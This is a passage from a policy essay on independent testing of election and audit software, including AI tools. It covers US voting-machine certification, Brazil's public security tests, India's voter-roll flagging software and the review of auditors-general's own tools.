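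The three-vote rule stops one party from taking over the commission but does not protect against a president who leaves it empty. A body that certifies AI would need safeguards against vacancies. For example, members could stay until their successors arrive, and a president could be allowed to remove them only for serious misconduct. After *Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to limit removal in this way for a federal body with executive powers. States could set such a limit for their own certifiers where their constitutions allow it.

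Existing certificates are better protected than the positions of the commissioners who adopted the rules behind them. *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (Center for American Progress, September 2026), which Hovland co-wrote, cites the procedure in the commission's manual. The commission must investigate, notify the maker of the fault and give it a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing a certificate. New commissioners could rewrite the manual, but until then a maker could challenge a withdrawal that skipped those steps.

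### The machines from Puerto Rico

While the dispute over the guidelines went on, federal officials were also examining voting machines outside the certification scheme. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies and was then headed by Tulsi Gabbard, obtained equipment that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections. Reuters linked the May 2025 operation to allegations that Venezuela had hacked the island's machines. The office denied the link and said it was looking for technical weaknesses.

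The legal basis for the testing is unclear. The Help America Vote Act gives intelligence agencies no role in checking voting equipment. Gabbard's office relied on consent, saying that the US attorney in Puerto Rico, with agents of the FBI and Homeland Security, had "facilitated the voluntary turnover" of hardware and software. Senator Padilla's office (2026) published a letter to Gabbard of 10 February that instead described a seizure and demanded an explanation. In *Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard's office obtained and tested voting machines*, Lyngaas reports that a former senior intelligence official told CNN the work went well beyond the office's authority and expertise. Even if local officials agreed freely, an agency that answers to the president took election equipment away to test in private.

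The testing was done by Mojave Research, a small security company that had never examined an election system before. It spent six weeks on the work in the basement of its chief executive, Jason Wareham. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026) gives the company's account of the results, which it presented at a hackers' conference in August 2026. The system, made by Dominion (now Liberty Vote), had at least twelve serious vulnerabilities in its commercial software, and the testers exploited five. None was new, and all had existing fixes. Passwords were weak or written into the software, and firewalls were switched off. The testers found no evidence that anyone had used these weaknesses or altered a vote.

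Experts disagreed about one of the more alarming findings. The intelligence office said cellular modems in the system had connected to networks outside the United States. Kevin Skoglund, a specialist in voting-machine security, replied that counties sometimes use modems to send encrypted totals and that these were probably plugged in for only a few minutes on election night. Mojave saw the modems as additional ways into the system. Puerto Rico's voters mark paper ballots by hand and each precinct prints its totals, so a changed result would be hard to hide either way.

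The review covered one system in one jurisdiction, and Wareham called the report preliminary. It is still useful evidence about certification because known flaws stayed in the system during an election even though fixes were available. This kind of problem is to be expected when each update needs approval and local officials have to install it.

The way the work ended shows the danger of letting the executive choose the tester. The company says officials had asked it to expand the team from about 10 people to 60 for further work before the midterm elections. In October 2025 it received a stop-work order instead. Wareham said a group close to the White House was dissatisfied because he would not declare that Trump had won the 2020 election, and that its members spread a false claim that George Soros, a billionaire donor to liberal causes, funded the company. Wareham has no direct proof that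 this ended the contract, and the intelligence office said the company had simply finished its analysis. But he submitted a sworn declaration to the office in September 2025, before the order came. CNN reviewed the declaration, Lyngaas reports in *When they didn't find fraud while testing a voting machine*.

Mojave's executives said the officials supervising them directly never asked for a false or slanted finding. The pressure they describe came from people who could affect the company's next contract. The Court of Justice was worried about similar influence, through funding and careers, in the Austrian case.

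The report also went to the wrong people. Even a test that finds real faults does not improve the machines unless the maker or the voters learn of them. Under the certification scheme, the maker learns of a fault because it must correct it to get its certificate, and the public can read the test report. Mojave delivered its findings to the intelligence office in July 2025. More than a year later, the office had not published them, and Liberty Vote said it had never received them.

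ProPublica reported another such plan in October 2026, in an article reposted by Slashdot (2026). According to the article, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security had wanted the government's cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it. Officials in Brazil and India have invited outsiders to attack their machines, but those tests take place openly and under the electoral body's own rules.

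### AI tools that escape certification

The Help America Vote Act defines a voting system as the equipment used to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and keep the audit trail. Election offices mostly use AI for other tasks, which include comparing signatures on postal ballots, looking for duplicate or ineligible names on the voter roll, and helping staff find voters in an electronic poll book, a tablet that replaces the printed list at the polling station. Officials use these tools to decide who may vote or whose ballot to open, but the federal certificate does not cover them.

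Voter registration databases and poll books may be easier targets than voting machines. In a January 2020 report, which the White House declassified in July 2026, the National Intelligence Council judged that vote counting would be hard to manipulate widely because paper records and audits would very likely reveal it. The Council found registration databases and poll books more exposed, and an attacker who altered them could keep people from voting or force them to use provisional ballots. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) summarises these findings.

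Version 2.0 of the guidelines requires that no software error can undetectably change a result. In practice this means paper ballots that officials can recount. Software that checks signatures on ballot envelopes has no equivalent safeguard. If it contributes to the rejection of a valid envelope, the ballot inside is not counted, and even a perfect recount would not find the mistake.

Signature software scores how closely the signature on each envelope matches the one on file. It accepts envelopes that score above a set threshold, and staff review the rest. To take invented figures, suppose a county receives 400,000 envelopes, of which 400 have false signatures, and staff wrongly reject 1 per cent of the genuine signatures they review.

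| Threshold | Share of genuine signatures accepted automatically | False signatures accepted automatically | Genuine signatures sent to staff | Genuine voters wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 20 | 159,840 | about 1,600 |
| Lenient | 80% | 80 | 79,920 | about 800 |

The lenient threshold accepts 60 more false signatures but wrongly rejects about 800 fewer genuine ones. A laboratory could measure both kinds of error, and should check whether they are more common among young voters, whose signatures often vary, or people with a disability. As with inflation forecasts, the tester should report the two errors separately and leave the choice of threshold to others, because the parties disagree about how to weigh a fraudulent vote against a genuine vote wrongly rejected.

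In 2020, Clark County, Nevada, ran its signature-matching software at a more lenient setting than the maker's default, and the Trump campaign and the state's Republican party sued to stop it. A state judge refused to block it because the plaintiffs had not shown that the setting let any fraudulent ballot through. An independent test of the error rates at each setting would have given both sides better evidence.

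Matching names on voter rolls can do more damage, because people who lose their registration may discover it only at the polling station. Kansas's former Crosscheck programme compared names and birth dates across states to find people registered twice. Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated in 2020 that one of its suggested purging strategies would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Crosscheck used simple rules, and a learned model might be more accurate, but no federal certificate would establish that.

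The Department of Homeland Security also runs a matching tool, SAVE, a database for checking citizenship. Since 2025 it has let states upload voter lists to SAVE in bulk. Texas announced in October 2025 that SAVE had flagged 2,724 possible non-citizens on its roll, but some counties then found that some of these people had already proved their citizenship. A state that relies on SAVE gets its evidence about who may vote from a department under the president, through a tool the commission doesn't certify.

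The commission has begun to fill part of the gap with a voluntary programme, the Election Supporting Technology Evaluation Program. It began with a pilot for electronic poll books and has written requirements for them, largely on security, accessibility and ease of use. Testing against these requirements would reveal an unencrypted tablet, but would not measure how often a model confuses two voters with similar names. Because the programme is voluntary, a maker with a weak product can stay out of it unless states insist. Some states have their own schemes. In Indiana, Ball State University examines voting systems and poll books for election officials, so the state can rely on engineers who work for neither the maker nor a federal agency.

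State laws on AI and elections mostly concern deepfakes in campaign advertising, not the tools election offices use. Arizona's legislature voted in 2023 to ban AI from election equipment, but the governor vetoed the bill. Rules on signature-checking software, some of which predate the current interest in AI, are more useful. In California, software alone may not reject a ballot. Two election officials must each find, beyond reasonable doubt, that the signature is not the voter's. This protects genuine voters from wrongful rejection by the software but leaves the signatures it accepts unchecked. Colorado requires counties to audit samples of the signatures their machines accept, which can reveal wrongly accepted signatures, but each county audits the machine it chose and set up itself.

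## Brazil and India: electoral bodies that arrange their own tests

In Brazil and India, the body that runs national elections also decides who tests its software, much as Colorado's counties audit signature software that they chose themselves. Brazil's electoral body invites outsiders to attack its voting systems before each election and publishes what they find. India's Election Commission has professors and a government laboratory examine its voting machines. But no outsider is known to have tested the software it used in 2025 and 2026 to question the registration of tens of millions of voters.

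### A court that runs elections

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) has seven members. Five are judges from the country's two highest courts, and the president of the republic appoints two lawyers from lists that the Supreme Federal Court draws up. The TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, told diplomats in August that the court combines judicial, administrative, advisory and regulatory functions for the whole electoral process (TSE, *Sessão Informativa para as Embaixadas*, 2026). The TSE develops the voting software, writes the rules for inspecting it, and hears lawsuits from candidates who believe the software failed.

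Under this system, no ministry can hold up an election by refusing a certificate. The drawback is that the TSE also rules on complaints about the machines it is responsible for. In November 2022, after President Jair Bolsonaro lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Bolsonaro's party asked the TSE to annul second-round votes from older machines because of an error in their logs. Alexandre de Moraes, then the TSE's president, rejected the request and fined the party's coalition about 22.9 million reais for litigating in bad faith. The complaint was weak because the same machines had been used in the first round, when the party won many seats in Congress, and the party did not challenge those results.

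The TSE planned to use 560,011 machines in the election of 4 October 2026. Voters type in a candidate's number, and the machine keeps no paper record of each vote. When voting ends, it prints its totals, which the parties can compare with the figures the TSE publishes. This comparison would reveal a change made after the printout, but not a program that had recorded the wrong votes. Brazil therefore has to rely on software testing much more than the United States, where officials can usually recount paper ballots. The voting program is not AI, but most of the same tests would suit an AI tool.

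### Opening the code and attacking the system

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.673* (2021), which the court has amended several times, governs inspection and audit. Article 9 gives listed institutions early access to the systems from 12 months before the first round, including political parties, the bar association, public prosecutors and the federal audit court. Their specialists read the source code in a room at the TSE. The court then turns the code into working programs at a public ceremony, and several institutions sign them digitally before the court seals them. On 3 October 2026, the day before the vote, the TSE checked that the installed programs matched the sealed ones, according to iG Último Segundo's *TSE faz teste final de sistemas e emite zerézima* (2026). This check can confirm that nobody has replaced the programs, but it doesn't test whether they work.

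Any adult Brazilian may apply to take part in the next stage, a public security test that the TSE has held eight times since 2009. In the 2017 test, a team led by the computer scientist Diego Aranha used serious flaws to run its own code on a voting machine, and the TSE repaired them before the 2018 election.

TSE's *Relatório Parcial do Teste Público de Segurança dos Sistemas Eleitorais 2025* (2025) reports that the court initially accepted 149 people for the latest round. Applicants submitted 109 plans of attack, and the court's regulating commission approved 38. Investigators could inspect the source code for two weeks in October 2025. From 1 to 5 December, 26 of them came to the TSE's headquarters and carried out 29 plans, ten of them only in part.

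A separate evaluating commission judged the results. The TSE appointed its nine members: one of the court's own judges, four academics, and specialists from the federal prosecution service, the bar association, the federal audit court and the federal police. Only the police belong to the executive. TSE's *Relatório Parcial da Comissão Avaliadora* (2025) describes four plans that produced findings:

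| Part of the system | What the investigators found | What the evaluators recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Program that prepares data for the machines | A user could list the contents of protected folders by typing the path in an unusual form, but could not change the files | Repair and retest |
| Software that sends and receives result files | A check against malicious archives missed some dangerous file paths | Repair and retest |
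| Kit that transmits results | Closing the log window with the Escape key a second time shut the whole program | Repair and retest |
| The same kit | Three outdated software libraries had known flaws | No retest, because the TSE's staff had already corrected the problem |

The evaluators concluded that none of this compromised the votes, their secrecy or the result. One investigator had also used an AI model to try to work out the order of the votes from a machine's records, but found nothing. Had the attack worked, anyone who knew the order in which people had voted could have learned their choices.

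The two commissions disagreed about the malicious-archive finding. A compressed archive can contain a file whose path sends it to the wrong folder, where it might overwrite a program. The TSE's software checked for paths that lead out of the intended folder but missed those that start at the top of the disk. The evaluators called this a real security flaw, although the investigator had not broken through the defences in front of it. The regulating commission replied that it was not a real flaw in context, because the software accepts files only from authenticated senders and checks their digital signatures.

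The regulating commission promised a repair but refused to switch off the other defences for the retest, because the software would then behave differently from the real system. It thought reading the corrected code was enough. That is reasonable for judging the danger on election day, but a second layer of defence matters only when the first has failed, so the TSE should also test the repaired check on its own, in a separate copy of the program. The evaluators had asked for conditions that would allow a proper test of the repair, but only the court's own commission could decide how the retest would work.

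The TSE scheduled the retest for 13 to 15 May 2026 and planned to call back the investigators to repeat their attacks on the repaired version. At the equivalent stage in May 2022, more than 20 specialists failed to disrupt the system in three days, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Bringing back the person who found a fault is a good rule, because the developer then can't declare the fault repaired on its own word.

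The two December reports also differ on how much the investigators tested. According to the regulating commission, investigators chose not to run six of the approved plans. In one of the six, a team had hoped to use machine learning to identify the keys a voter pressed from their sound, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The evaluators' report lists all six as carried out without a finding, so anyone who read only that report would wrongly believe that the machine had withstood those attacks.

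The TSE also limits what outsiders may attack. The test covers the preparation of the machines, voting, counting, and the transmission and receipt of results. It does not cover the voter register, although Nunes Marques described the court's biometric database as the largest in Brazil. Software that compares fingerprints or faces is more likely to use AI than software that adds up votes.

### Voting with known answers

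On election day, Brazilian officials run an integrity test on a sample of voting machines. They type the votes from completed paper ballots into each machine and check that its totals match. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.693* (2022) required this test on 20 machines, and a check of the installed programs on three more, in each state with up to 15,000 polling sections.

Whether 20 machines are enough depends on how many are faulty. If a share *p* of a state's machines is faulty, a random sample of *n* machines has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of including at least one of them. A sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including a faulty machine if 5 per cent are faulty, but only an 18 per cent chance if 1 per cent are. Sampling 20 machines in each of the 26 states and the federal district gives a national sample of 540, which would almost certainly include a faulty machine if 1 per cent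 were faulty across the country. The sample therefore protects a presidential election much better than a governor's race in a small state.

A rigged program might also detect the test and behave correctly until it ends. Most voters in a normal election unlock the machine with a fingerprint, but officials typing in prepared ballots cannot, and that difference could reveal the test. In September 2022 the TSE therefore adopted a second version, in which volunteers at real polling places unlock the machine with their fingerprints, and first tried it on election day that October. The TSE (2026) included both versions in amendments to its rules in March.

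Other institutions can check that officials carry out the test properly. Under an agreement with São Paulo's regional electoral court (TRE-SP, *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica*, 2026), auditors from the state's audit court examine the test in supplementary elections.

### The armed forces as inspectors

Some of the best criticism of the election-day test came from the armed forces. In September 2021 Luís Roberto Barroso, then the TSE's president, invited them to join a new commission on election transparency. Bolsonaro had claimed for years, without evidence, that the machines allowed fraud, and approval from the armed forces might have reassured his supporters, who trusted them. But Bolsonaro, as president, commanded the armed forces and was about to seek re-election, so the inspectors would answer to one of the candidates.

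The court's resolution of December 2021 also made the armed forces an official inspecting body. According to the TSE's reply in May (TSE 2022), their representative argued that the election-day sample was so small in each state that it gave an average confidence level of only 66 per cent. He also wanted the test to reproduce fingerprint identification. The arithmetic above partly supports his point about the sample, and the court adopted a version of his fingerprint proposal. In June the TSE reported that it had accepted ten of the military's 15 suggestions for the 2022 election, postponed four and rejected one, according to Brasil de Fato.

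By then the technical exchange had become a political dispute. Three days before the TSE published those figures, the defence ministry had implied that the court was not listening to the armed forces. According to The Brazilian Report, the defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, told a Senate committee that the armed forces would "go until the end" in their mission to improve transparency and security. In July Bolsonaro used the military's suggestions to attack the voting system before foreign ambassadors. The TSE later barred him from office until 2030 for abuse of power over that meeting.

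On 1 August, Nogueira asked for "most urgent" access to the source code. The TSE answered that the code had been open to all inspecting bodies since the previous October, Itabira Online reported. Nine members of the armed forces began their inspection two days later. On 8 August, Edson Fachin, by then the court's president, removed one of them, Colonel Ricardo Sant'Anna, for spreading false claims about the machines on social media. In a decision quoted by Congresso em Foco, Fachin wrote that parties may send partisan observers, but that people who reject the system from the outset should not assess whether it meets the requirements.

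The same day, the TSE refused to give the armed forces files from the 2014 and 2018 elections, according to the Correio Braziliense (2022), because inspecting bodies had no role in reviewing past votes. The refusal kept the inspection within its purpose but gave critics a new complaint.

The defence ministry delivered its report, which identified no fraud, on 9 November 2022, ten days after Lula's victory. According to the report, as quoted by Rádio Cultura Foz (2022), the integrity test without fingerprints had gone as planned, and a sample of printed machine totals matched the TSE's published data. Moraes welcomed the report "with satisfaction". The military inspectors also reported that they could read the code but not run it, that too few voters had taken part in the fingerprint version of the test, and that the way the court compiled the programs was a possible security risk.

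The next day, the ministry announced that the report had not ruled out fraud. That was true, but no inspection of a sample could have ruled it out. Bolsonaro's supporters were camping outside army barracks and calling for the military to intervene, and the statement gave them a reason to stay. A tester with no stake in the election would have explained the limits of its methods from the start.

Accounts differ on how much Bolsonaro influenced the report. His former aide Mauro Cid testified that Bolsonaro had pressed for a harsher one, while Nogueira denied changing it at Bolsonaro's request. In September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Federal Court convicted Bolsonaro, Nogueira and others of attempting a coup.

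The armed forces have a fair case on the technical work. The TSE had invited them, they raised real weaknesses, and their report confirmed results that their commander-in-chief disliked. Reading code without running it is also a poor way to find faults. But they answered to a minister, who could decide when to demand access, how to describe the court's answers and what to add to the findings. Agência Brasil (2022) reported that the federal audit court examined the same system that year and found no relevant risks for the election. The audit court assists Congress and takes no orders from the president, so no candidate could speak for it.

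On 26 September 2023 the TSE removed the armed forces from its list of inspecting bodies. Moraes argued that inspecting elections did not fit their constitutional role. The TSE also removed the Supreme Federal Court, three of whose judges sit on the TSE. The executive still has a role, because the armed forces help organise elections and the federal police help evaluate the public security test. However, the police are one of nine evaluators and assess only individual findings.

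The political attacks continued after the change. In July 2026, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, criticised the system at a meeting with diplomats, and the TSE again defended the machines, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE reafirma mecanismos de segurança das urnas eletrônicas após críticas* (2026).

### India's voter-roll software

India's constitution gives the Election Commission control of elections and voter rolls. Under a 2023 law, a committee of the prime minister, another minister and the leader of the opposition selects the Commission's members, so the government has a majority on the committee. In June 2025 the Commission began a "special intensive revision" of the rolls in Bihar and later extended it to 12 more states and territories. Voters had to submit new forms and, in the extended revision, link themselves or a relative to a roll from 2002 to 2004.

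The Commission used two kinds of software, the older of which looks for people registered twice. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, says it uses machine learning to compare names, relatives, ages, addresses and photographs, which makes it AI in the ordinary sense. Officials told the journalists that the Commission had not used it in Bihar. On 24 November 2025 the Commission told India's Supreme Court that the program's accuracy was "variable" and that many suspected duplicates had turned out to be different people. The Commission then switched the program back on midway through the revision in the 12 states and territories, without the thorough field checks its own manual prescribed.

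The newer program links voters to the old rolls and flags what the Commission calls "logical discrepancies". The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that these include implausible age gaps between voters and their relatives. In West Bengal the program flagged a voter if the parent named on the form was less than 15 years older, or if more than six voters claimed the same parent. These rules need only subtraction or counting, so this part is not AI in any useful sense. Matching names with different spellings may involve a learned model, but the Commission has not published enough to tell. Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister and an opponent of the revision, complained in January 2026 that AI used to digitise the old rolls had introduced errors that now counted against voters.

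A voter summoned to a hearing because of a software error faces the same problem whether the software used a neural network or simple subtraction. A law that required testing only for AI would miss much of this software, and the Commission could avoid testing by using simpler rules in its software.

### From a flag to a removal

The program flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, or 17 per cent of the electorate, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41 per cent, according to summaries that The Reporters' Collective obtained. Such high rates are probably due more to the records than to the voters. Ages in old Indian rolls are often estimates, and large families are common.

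The journalists called the software untested and found no written instructions, protocols or manuals for it. A member of a civil society coalition used India's freedom of information law to ask the Commission for its definition of a logical discrepancy. The Commission replied that it had none on record, according to The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes ‘logical discrepancy’ in SIR*. Without a definition, a tester cannot tell a correct flag from a wrong one. The Commission also had no figure for the number of notices sent to voters. Prabal's *SIR row* reports that the Commission admitted one fault, a glitch in West Bengal that marked voters as missing from the old rolls although local officials had found them there.

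The Commission's main answer was that its software only flags voters and that an electoral officer must consider each case before removing anyone. But the 13.1 million flags in West Bengal amount to an average of about 44,600 for each of its 294 constituencies. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission kept adding new filters and that local officers, unable to meet their deadlines, printed notices in bulk and signed them all. In October 2026, the group reported that the chief electoral officer of Uttar Pradesh had admitted that the Commission's system generated more than 85,000 deletion forms without a reason. These forms do not themselves remove voters, but they go further than flagging them.

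Most early removals had other causes. Bihar's draft roll in August 2025 left out about 6.5 million people, and West Bengal's in December left out about 5.8 million, mainly because officials had recorded them as dead, absent, moved or registered twice. On 14 August 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to publish the names missing from Bihar's draft, with the reasons for their omission.

In January 2026 the Court ordered the Commission to display the names of voters the software had flagged in West Bengal at local offices, and to let representatives submit documents for them. On 20 February it had judges take over the disputed cases, because the state government and the Commission did not trust each other. About six million cases were still open when the final roll appeared at the end of that month. The judges rejected about 2.7 million of these voters, many of whom still had appeals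 pending when the state voted in April. The rejections do not prove that the flags were right, because a genuine voter can also be rejected for lacking an old document.

The orders made the flags visible and gave voters more independent decision-makers, but they did not establish how often the software was wrong. An outside tester could have estimated this before the first notice went out, by investigating a random sample of a few thousand flagged voters. The tester could also have used that sample to check The Wire's argument, based on district data, that the rules penalised particular communities.

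### What a 1 per cent error means

Even a matching tool that correctly clears 99 per cent of genuine voters can do a great deal of harm on a roll of this size. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of a state's 70 million voters, 700,000 people have to find documents and perhaps lose a day's wages to attend a hearing. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for the Commission's software.

Suppose the tool also correctly finds 180,000 duplicate entries. Officials then have 880,000 cases, about four in five of which concern genuine voters. If the hearings wrongly reject 5 per cent of those voters, 35,000 people lose their vote. Cutting the tool's error rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the number of genuine voters flagged to 70,000 and, if the hearings were equally careful, the number wrongly removed to 3,500. Whoever tests such a tool should therefore report how many people it wrongly flags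 as well as its percentage accuracy.

### Stricter checks for the voting machines

India's voting machines receive far more scrutiny. Two state-owned companies make them. A technical committee, mostly professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology, advises the Commission on their design, and a testing directorate in the electronics ministry examines them. The manufacturers' engineers check each machine before an election, and party representatives may watch and take part in mock votes.

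The executive has a larger role in India than in Brazil, since the government owns the manufacturers and runs the testing directorate. The Commission also keeps the source code secret. But each machine prints a paper slip that the voter can see through a window, and officials compare the slips with the electronic count at five randomly chosen polling stations in each state assembly constituency. That comparison could still reveal a faulty program that the ministry's testers missed.

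In April 2024 India's Supreme Court refused to order a count of every paper slip, but it allowed candidates who finish second or third to request a check of the memory in 5 per cent of the machines in each assembly constituency. The candidates pay for the check and get a refund if it reveals tampering. The manufacturers' engineers carry it out, so the manufacturers still examine their own machines.

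The roll software has no equivalent of the paper slip. A voter who receives a notice can contest the flag but cannot find out how many neighbours the same rule wrongly flagged. The Commission would first have to define "logical discrepancy" in writing, but it could then ask its technical committee to examine the software and publish the error rates before the next revision, without giving any ministry a role.

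## Auditors-general: who audits the auditor's AI

An auditor-general usually audits the government agencies that have enough engineers to test its AI, so those agencies have an interest in the audit results.

Suppose the finance ministry tests the audit office's program for detecting fraudulent invoices. Its engineers plant false invoices among real ones and count how many the program finds. They might learn that it catches duplicates but misses contracts split to stay below the limit for competitive tendering. The audit office could use that result to improve the program, but officials could use it to work out which irregularities the program would miss. A ministry in this position would gain more by quickly approving a weak program than by delaying it.

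### What the auditors' declarations require

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which sets standards for national audit offices, adopted *The Lima Declaration* in 1977. The declaration is based on the idea that an audit office can work objectively only if it is independent of the bodies it audits. *Making SAI independence a reality*, a paper from the Pacific association of audit offices (PASAI), describes a UN General Assembly resolution that also recognised this. According to *What is SAI independence*, a guide from INTOSAI's development body (IDI), the Lima principles leave an office free to choose what it audits and to draft its own reports. The office should also be able to ask parliament directly for money and spend it as it sees fit.

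INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* followed in 2007 with eight more detailed principles, which PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence* lists in short form. Neither declaration mentions AI, but four of the Mexico principles have fairly clear consequences for anyone who wants to test an auditor's software.

| Mexico principle | Consequence for testing the auditor's AI |
|---|---|
| A broad mandate and full discretion | No ministry may choose the auditor's tools or decide which irregularities they look for |
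| Unrestricted access to information | A ministry may not withhold its ledgers until it has approved the software that will read them |
| Freedom to decide the content and timing of reports | A test may not hold up a report or reveal its findings early |
| Financial, managerial and administrative autonomy | The office needs its own money for engineers and outside tests |

The declarations are not binding. In resolution 79/231 the UN General Assembly encouraged states to apply them, but only in a manner consistent with their own institutions. The Mexico Declaration acknowledges that no audit office meets all of its detailed provisions. Audit offices often lack money. In 2019 Canada's interim auditor general, Sylvain Ricard, told members of parliament that his office had dropped planned audits, including one on cybersecurity, for lack of funds. An office that short of money will find it hard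 to pay for a test of its own software.

The principles protect auditors from direction but don't exempt them from examination. PASAI's *SAI independence checklist* advises an office that wants more control over its money and staff to accept full accountability for them in return. An AI tool is one of those resources, so an audit office can't use the declarations to refuse every outside test.

INTOSAI's latest statement on AI, the *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025), contains nothing on who should test auditors' own AI tools. INTOSAI's members adopted the declaration at a congress in Egypt from 27 to 31 October 2025. They called for a "hybrid model" that combines AI with the auditor's expertise, and for a governance framework to deal with risks such as algorithmic bias and poor data security. They also stressed the importance of auditing governments' use of AI. The declaration is more specific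 about audits of central banks, calling for mandates that are clearly defined in law and preserve the independence of both the bank and its auditor.

Egypt, which hosted the congress, is an example of how little a declaration can do against a determined government. In March 2016 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi dismissed the head of the country's audit office, Hisham Geneina, who had publicly estimated the cost of corruption at hundreds of billions of Egyptian pounds.

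### Foreign colleagues by invitation

In a peer review, an audit office invites colleagues from other countries to examine its work. The two sides first agree in writing on what the review will cover. The reviewers then read audit files, interview staff and compare the office's practice with international standards. They show the office a draft, consider its comments and deliver a report, which the office may publish. In 2010, for example, Australia's audit office led a review of Canada's.

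Review by foreign auditors suits AI in some ways. They understand what the tool is for, have no stake in the host country's budget disputes and take no orders from its ministers. They can examine real audit files without giving the finance ministry advance notice of the findings. Confidential files may still be a problem, since an office that audits the army or the intelligence services cannot easily show its records to foreigners.

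The method's main weakness is that the office under review chooses the reviewers, the subject and often the date. An office that doubts its fraud-detection program can ask for a review of its staff training instead. The reviewers may also expect the office to review them later, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, has proposed peer reviews at least every five years for officers such as the Auditor General. It also proposed that outside experts review each office halfway through its head's term and report to the responsible parliamentary committee. A fixed timetable would prevent an office from avoiding review altogether, but if reviews were five years apart, the office would probably replace its AI model several times between them.

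### An outside auditor chosen with parliament's help

The United Kingdom has a permanent arrangement for auditing its National Audit Office. The Public Accounts Commission, a committee of members of parliament, appoints an outside auditor, normally an accounting firm, to check the office's accounts. The auditor can also examine whether the office uses its resources economically, efficiently and effectively. Only one minister, the Leader of the House of Commons, sits on the commission.

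In Australia, a separate officer, the Independent Auditor, audits the accounts of the Australian National Audit Office and may carry out a performance audit of it at any time. The government proposes a candidate, but the appointment may proceed only if parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit approves.

Both countries' outside auditors could investigate an AI tool, because a tool that wastes auditors' time on false alarms is a matter of efficiency. They would not need the audit office's invitation, which is an advantage over peer review. But neither country's law requires them to test software, and an accounting firm may know no more about language models than the office does. The parliamentary committee could ask for AI expertise when it selects the auditor.

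Canada gives ministers more influence. Under the Auditor General Act, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, nominates the auditor who examines the office's receipts and spending and reports to the House of Commons. This financial check exposes few secrets. If the same auditor also tested the office's AI, the government would be choosing who tests a program that searches the government's own accounts.

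### Who checks compliance in Canada

The Treasury Board also sets technology rules for federal institutions, and its secretariat writes most of them. Canada's Auditor General and Chief Electoral Officer are "agents of Parliament", which means they report to Parliament instead of to a minister. The Auditor General audits the secretariat, so it would be awkward for the secretariat to enforce its technology rules on the Auditor General's software.

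Section 6.5.1 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025) makes the heads of seven such offices "solely responsible for monitoring and ensuring compliance with this directive within their organizations". The Auditor General therefore checks whether their own office follows the rules on matters such as cyber security and outdated software. Section 6.5.2 also exempts the seven offices from submitting projects to the government's architecture review board. Ordinary departments must do so when a proposal involves emerging technologies, which would normally include a new AI tool. Neither section names another reviewer to replace the government's.

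The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the rules on AI itself, covering software that makes or supports administrative decisions. Departments must assess such a system's impact and test it for bias. If the possible harm is more than slight, they must also have outside experts review the system and publish at least a summary of that review. The 2023 version excluded agents of Parliament completely, although they could agree with the secretariat to adopt the directive's requirements.

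That exclusion very probably no longer applies. The secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting it so that the protections would reach more people. The 2024 edition of the secretariat's guide to the directive's scope still listed agents of Parliament among the excluded institutions, but the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* of 24 June 2025 no longer does.

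It is less clear who now checks their compliance. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive*, a November 2024 draft, had no clause like section 6.5.1. It required every institution to send the secretariat a summary of how a system meets the directive's requirements before using the system, and made the secretariat responsible for monitoring. If the final version applies those provisions to the Auditor General, the auditor must report on its software to an office it audits. The secretariat could learn from the summary what the software does, although the summary is not a request for permission.

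Approval is a more serious matter. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a system in the highest of four impact classes could operate only with the Treasury Board's consent. If that rule survived and now covers agents of Parliament, the cabinet ministers on the Board could decide whether the Chief Electoral Officer may use such a system on the voter roll. The directive should apply to these offices, because a voter whom faulty software removes from the roll suffers the same harm whoever runs the software. But the offices need their own version of section 6.5.1, which would replace the secretariat's monitoring with a duty to publish an outside expert's review.

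The directive matters less to the Auditor General than to the Chief Electoral Officer. It covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and a finding about a department's accounts is not usually one of them. The directive would cover a program that screens applicants for jobs at the audit office. It would probably not cover the tool that matters most to the office's work, which searches ledgers for fraud, as long as that tool only supports audits.

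### An audit court's assistant

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, shows how little outsiders may learn about an auditor's AI. In 2023 the court introduced ChatTCU, a generative assistant based on OpenAI's models, and was still using it in 2025. Staff use it to summarise documents, draft text and ask questions about the court's cases.

The court's own technology staff developed ChatTCU and tried it out with colleagues before making it widely available. There is no known outside test of its accuracy or published standard that it had to meet. The assistant may work well, but without such a test, a ministry accused of wasting money can't tell how often it misreads a contract. The court's specialists helped evaluate the security of Brazil's voting software, but ChatTCU has not had a comparable public test.

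Testing a summary is fairly simple, because the tester can compare it with the original document. A program that searches for irregular payments is much harder to test. Auditors investigate the payments it flags, so they soon know how many flags were false, but they rarely check the rest, which is where any irregular payments it missed would be.

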